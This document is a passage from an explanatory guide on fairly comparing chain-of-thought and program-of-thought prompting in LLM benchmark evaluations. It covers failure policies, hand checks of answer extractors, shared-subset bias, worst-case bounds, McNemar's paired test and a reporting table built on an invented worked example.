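A more generous version gives CoT two attempts at every question, or 2,000 calls. Suppose each attempt gets 700 right, and 620 of those are on the same questions. On another 160 questions, exactly one attempt is right, and two differing answers don't provide a majority. Picking one at random gives 620 + 80 = 700 right answers on average, the same as a single attempt. Even a perfect chooser would get only 780 right, compared with 789 for PoT with the fallback, so in this case extra calls alone can't explain PoT's lead.

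The result depends on how much the two CoT attempts vary, so the evaluator has to run the second attempts to measure this. If both attempts were right on only 560 questions, exactly one would be right on another 280. A method that chose the right answer on 82% of those 280 questions would bring CoT level with PoT and its fallback. A third attempt would allow a majority vote, but CoT would then use about two and a half times as many calls as PoT with its fallback.

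The perfect chooser's score is called pass@2, and it counts a question as right if either of two attempts is right. The chooser uses the answer key, so comparing its score with that of a fallback that doesn't use the key would be unfair to PoT.

### Checking the extractor by hand

A hand check of the extractor should include responses from every method, because an extractor that works well on programs can still misread prose. The check should also include the responses that the software rejected, since those may contain clear answers.

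Checking by hand whether software extracts answers correctly can fall short, as a study of basic arithmetic shows. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 tasks such as sorting, adding and dividing. They hand-checked 500 responses and reported that their software had extracted the answer from 98.7%. They attributed 47% of the failures to contradictory answers, 31% to answers buried in very long responses and 22% to output such as endless repetition. They called these "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations" and cited this as a reason to exclude unreadable responses when calculating accuracy.

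That reasoning supports the opposite choice, because if the model is at fault, the failure belongs in its score. But a person could presumably have found an answer buried in the output, so the software was at fault for at least some of those failures.

With only 1.3% of responses unreadable, excluding them can raise a score by at most 1.3 points. This is harmless if the rate is similar for every model, but the check of 500 responses can't establish that because it covered fewer than ten per model on average. The reported figures also don't fit a sample of that size. A 98.7% success rate would mean 493.5 readable responses, and six or seven failures can't produce shares of 47%, 31% and 22%. The paper also gives 98.7% as the success rate for all 2.1 million responses, which is too many for people to have read.

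The larger problem is the definition of a readable answer. The software accepts a sorted list only if it contains the right numbers in the right order, and a division result only if it is close to the true value. It therefore treats any wrong answer to these tasks as unreadable. If unreadable responses were excluded from the total, as the paper's text says, every model with a readable answer would score 100%. Srivastava and colleagues' pseudocode contradicts the text by keeping every response in the total, which would avoid this result.

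The same rule can also create false successes. If other extraction methods fail, the software goes through the numbers in the last lines of a response and takes the first that passes the check. On a division question, it could take the correct result from the model's working even if the model then gave a different final answer. An extractor should therefore never have access to the correct answer.

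MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a safer way to extract answers from a benchmark in which models measure things in medical images, such as the size of a tumour. A strict parser accepts an answer only inside specified tags. A language model, which is not given the image or the reference answer, then rereads every response to find answers in other forms. It must quote the passage containing the answer, and the software checks that the quote appears in the response and takes the digits from that passage.

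| Task | Readable under strict rules | Readable after rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour size | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The documentation calls these figures "success" rates, but the strict ones are exactly 100% minus the share of responses that the parser rejected. They measure coverage, so they don't show whether the recovered answers were right. For Llama-3.2-11B on tumour size, coverage rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so its strict result was almost no evidence of its ability to measure tumours. The second reader can add missing answers but can't change an answer the strict parser found, so the strict parser's misreadings remain.

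For the 1,000-question comparison, two people could read all 200 responses with no usable answer, plus 200 randomly chosen usable responses from each method. They should do this without seeing the reference answers and, where possible, with any signs of the method removed. Suppose they find that the software misread three of the 200 CoT responses and none of the PoT ones. That is a rate of 1.5% for CoT, which implies about 15 errors among its 980 readable responses. If those errors mostly raised or mostly lowered CoT's score, they could change it by more than the one point by which PoT trails. Finding no errors in 200 PoT responses is reassuring, but PoT's true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.5%.

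If this check uncovers a fault in the scoring software, the evaluator can fix it, but then has to rescore every response from both methods and report the scores before and after the fix.

### Why dropped questions are not a random sample

Most failures don't occur at random, so dropping them can distort the comparison. Dropping them is harmless when they are random, as when a server goes down for ten minutes.

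In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) asked seven small models to turn clinical notes into structured data. Failures were more common for longer notes, though the relationship was weak. Discharge summaries were the longest notes, but they followed regular templates and were the easiest to process after adjusting for length. Physicians' notes were the hardest, as they contained dense strings of measurements and symbols that broke the format. For example, a blood pressure of 128/68 caused an error if the model didn't put it in quotation marks.

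The output format had an even larger effect. When Microsoft's Phi-4 extracted whatever medical information it could find, all of its JSON output was readable, compared with 61.7% of its XML and 44.9% of its YAML. An evaluator who dropped unreadable outputs would have tested Phi-4 on very different sets of notes depending on the format. Neveditsin and colleagues didn't check whether the extracted information was correct, so their results show that failures cluster around certain content, but not that the model would have made more mistakes there.

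To find that out, an evaluator can look at how the other method did on the dropped questions. This requires a joint table of results, which in the invented example might look like this:

| | CoT right | CoT wrong | CoT unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoT right | 540 | 142 | 8 | 690 |
| PoT wrong | 61 | 63 | 6 | 130 |
| PoT failed | 99 | 75 | 6 | 180 |
| Total | 700 | 280 | 20 | 1,000 |

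CoT got 601 right of the 820 questions where PoT's program ran (73%), but only 99 of the 180 where it failed (55%), so the latter were harder, at least for CoT. To keep its 84.1% accuracy on the full test, PoT would have needed about 151 right answers on those 180 questions, which seems unlikely given CoT's 99.

The questions on which a program fails aren't always harder than the rest. On the law-school puzzles described earlier, GPT-4 with CoT did about equally well whether or not the solver's formulation ran. The evaluator has to check in each case whether the failed questions were harder, which is possible only if both methods were run on every question.

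A common compromise is to score both methods only on the questions where both gave a usable answer. On the 806 such questions here, PoT gets 682 right (84.6%) and CoT gets 601 (74.6%), so PoT leads by ten points.

The shared subset gives both methods the same questions, so it fairly shows which is more accurate when both work. But PoT's crashes largely determine which questions remain, so the subset favours questions that suit programs. On the 194 excluded questions, CoT got 99 right and PoT got 8. Including them turns PoT's lead of 81 right answers on the subset into a deficit of 10 on the whole test.

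The subset also depends on which methods are compared. Adding a solver that fails on 300 questions would shrink it again and could change the gap between CoT and PoT, even though their answers stayed the same. Scores on shared subsets from different studies are therefore not comparable.

### Worst-case bounds

Bounds show how much the missing answers could matter without any assumption about how hard those questions were. The lower bound treats every missing answer as wrong and the upper bound treats every one as right. If a method gets *C* of *N* questions right and leaves *M* without a usable answer, its score lies between

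C/N and (C + M)/N

CoT's range is 70.0% to 72.0%, and PoT's is 69.0% to 87.0%. PoT could therefore trail CoT by as much as 3 points (69 − 72) or lead it by as much as 17 (87 − 70), so the missing answers could decide which method comes out ahead.

The two ranges mean different things, however. An unreadable CoT response may contain an answer that a person could find, so the evaluator can often narrow CoT's range by reading 20 responses. A crashed program contains no answer to find, so PoT would reach its upper bound only if someone repaired all 180 programs and every one then gave the right answer. For a user who needs an answer now, PoT's score without a fallback is 69.0%.

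Wide bounds show where more work would help. Reducing PoT's failures from 180 to 40 would narrow its range from 18 points to 4, whatever answers the repaired programs returned.

### McNemar's paired test

Even without missing answers, a small difference in accuracy could be due to which questions happened to be in the test. Both methods answered the same questions, so the evaluator should compare them question by question. McNemar's test does this using only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. If the methods are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one.

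Let *b* be the number of questions only PoT got right and *c* the number only CoT got right, with *n* = *b* + *c*. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting min(*b*, *c*) or fewer heads in *n* fair tosses, up to a maximum of 1:

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, min(b, c))] / 2ⁿ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. With failures counted as wrong, the joint table gives *b* = 142 + 8 = 150 and *c* = 61 + 99 = 160. The p-value is about 0.61, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

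The p-value doesn't give the size of the difference, so the evaluator should add a confidence interval. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

which is 1.76 percentage points here. PoT trails by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 points behind to 2.5 points ahead.

The test doesn't protect against a badly chosen failure policy:

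| Comparison with CoT | Only PoT right | Only CoT right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, failures wrong | 150 | 160 | 0.61 |
| All questions, PoT with CoT fallback | 150 | 61 | Below 0.001 |
| Shared subset of 806 questions | 142 | 61 | Below 0.001 |

All three results are valid, but they measure different things. With the fallback, the 99 questions on which PoT failed and CoT was right no longer count against PoT.

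Canoğlu and Qara used the exact test to compare methods on each model, counting missing predictions as wrong and including fallback answers. Their system beat Logic-LM on all ten combinations of model and dataset for FOLIO and ProverQA. After a correction for the number of tests, only the lead with GPT-5 Nano on FOLIO was statistically significant. There, their system did better on 21 questions and Logic-LM on 4. The other nine leads were too small to be significant on test sets of about 200 questions.

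To get more statistical power, they averaged the five models' results on each question before running the significance test. This avoids treating five answers to one question as if they came from five independent questions. The average lead on FOLIO was 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 8.5.

These tests treat the choice of questions as the only source of chance. The same model can also answer a question differently when run again, so evaluators need repeated runs to measure that variation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study that ran AI agents five times on each task. Two agents can be equally accurate even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. The second kind of failure matters for PoT because a program that crashes only sometimes is worth retrying.

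### Publishing raw outputs and failures

Readers who disagree with the failure policy can apply another one if they have the raw outputs. A useful file has one row per attempt, containing the log entries described earlier plus the question's identifier, the prompt, the extracted answer and the number of tokens. Anyone can use this file to rebuild the joint table and recalculate every score in this example.

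If a language model extracts or grades the answers, its outputs belong in the file too. MedVision warns that the model it uses to read answers gives different results from run to run on identical hardware, even when the software always picks the most likely next token. Rerunning the published code may therefore not reproduce the published scores.

Outcome labels should separate causes that need different fixes. MedVision labels each response as an answer in the expected format, an answer in another format, no answer, or a case its software couldn't decide. The last group is about 0.4% of responses, and reporting it separates the software's errors from the models' failures. A comparison with PoT needs more detailed labels, such as the crash, timeout and truncation categories described earlier.

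### Official guidance and evaluation software

The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers much of this procedure, although it mainly concerns comparisons between models and leaves some decisions about reasoning methods open:

| Step | What the guidance recommends | What it leaves to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Failure policy | The same scoring for every model, and preregistration (agreeing on the plan before collecting data) | How to score a question with no usable answer |
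| Format | Prompts that suit the model, if the aim is to measure what it can do | How to give prose and code prompts equal help |
| Budget | A record of reasoning effort and the number of attempts | Whether to equalise calls, tokens or retries |
| Extractor check | A comparison of automated scoring with human judgments on a representative sample | How many responses to read from each method |
| Raw outputs | Full logs, with the model version, code version and settings | Whether to publish the logs |
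| Failures | Systematic categories, based on reading failed responses | Which categories to use, and whether to report coverage |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | Paired tests and worst-case bounds |

The guidance always requires comparable scoring, but it allows prompts to differ if each model needs a different one to show what it can do. The same principle works for CoT and PoT. They need different prompts, but the same rule for missing answers should apply to both.

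The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, NIST asks evaluators to document their settings, debug their evaluations, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. NIST also suggests reporting results for individual questions alongside the totals, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. These last two practices would most help readers rescore failures.

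In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST tests a type of statistical model on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and finds that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This would help with sampling error, but evaluators using any statistical model still have to decide whether a crash should count as a wrong answer.

Evaluation software often determines by default how failures are handled. The international guidance recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because they provide standard ways to query models, handle errors and log results. This reduces programming mistakes, but evaluators still have to find out what the software does with an error. For example, the GSM8K and MMLU tests in lm-evaluation-harness treat missing answers differently, so two evaluators who report using the same software may handle failures differently without knowing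 it.

### A one-page reporting table

The completed table below reports the invented comparison. The breakdown of failures and the counts of repaired formats are also invented.

| Item | CoT | PoT | PoT with CoT fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules set before the run** | | | |
| Failure policy for the main score | Count wrong | Count wrong | Use CoT's answer; count wrong if unreadable |
| Retries allowed | None | None | None, apart from the fallback |
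| Format | Prose, then a final letter | Prose allowed, then one code block that returns a letter | As for PoT, then as for CoT |
| **Results on 1,000 questions** | | | |
| Right / wrong / no usable answer | 700 / 280 / 20 | 690 / 130 / 180 | 789 / 205 / 6 |
| Main score | 70.0% | 69.0% | 78.9% |
| Coverage | 98.0% | 82.0% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy on usable answers | 71.4% | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| Worst-case bounds | 70.0–72.0% | 69.0–87.0% | 78.9–79.5% |
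| Accuracy on the 806 shared questions | 74.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| **Comparison with CoT** | | | |
| Difference in main score (95% interval) | – | −1.0 (−4.5 to 2.5) | +8.9 (6.1 to 11.7) |
| Questions only this method / only CoT got right | – | 150 / 160 | 150 / 61 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | – | 0.61 | Below 0.001 |
| **Failures and format** | | | |
| Failures by type | 8 cut off, 9 with no letter, 3 with conflicting letters | 25 with no code, 35 syntax errors, 70 runtime errors, 20 timeouts, 10 cut off, 20 with no valid value | 6 unreadable after the fallback |
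| Format violations that the software could still read | 45 | 210 | Listed under CoT and PoT |
| **Budget** | | | |
| Model calls | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| Output tokens, including hidden reasoning | 300,000 | 150,000 | 204,000 |
| **Checks and records** | | | |
| Usable responses misread in the hand check | 3 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Covered by the other two checks |
| Responses with no usable answer read by hand | 20 of 20 | 180 of 180 | Covered by the other two checks |
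| Published files | Prompts, raw responses, extracted answers | Prompts, raw responses, code, outputs, errors | Both sets, with the source of each final answer |
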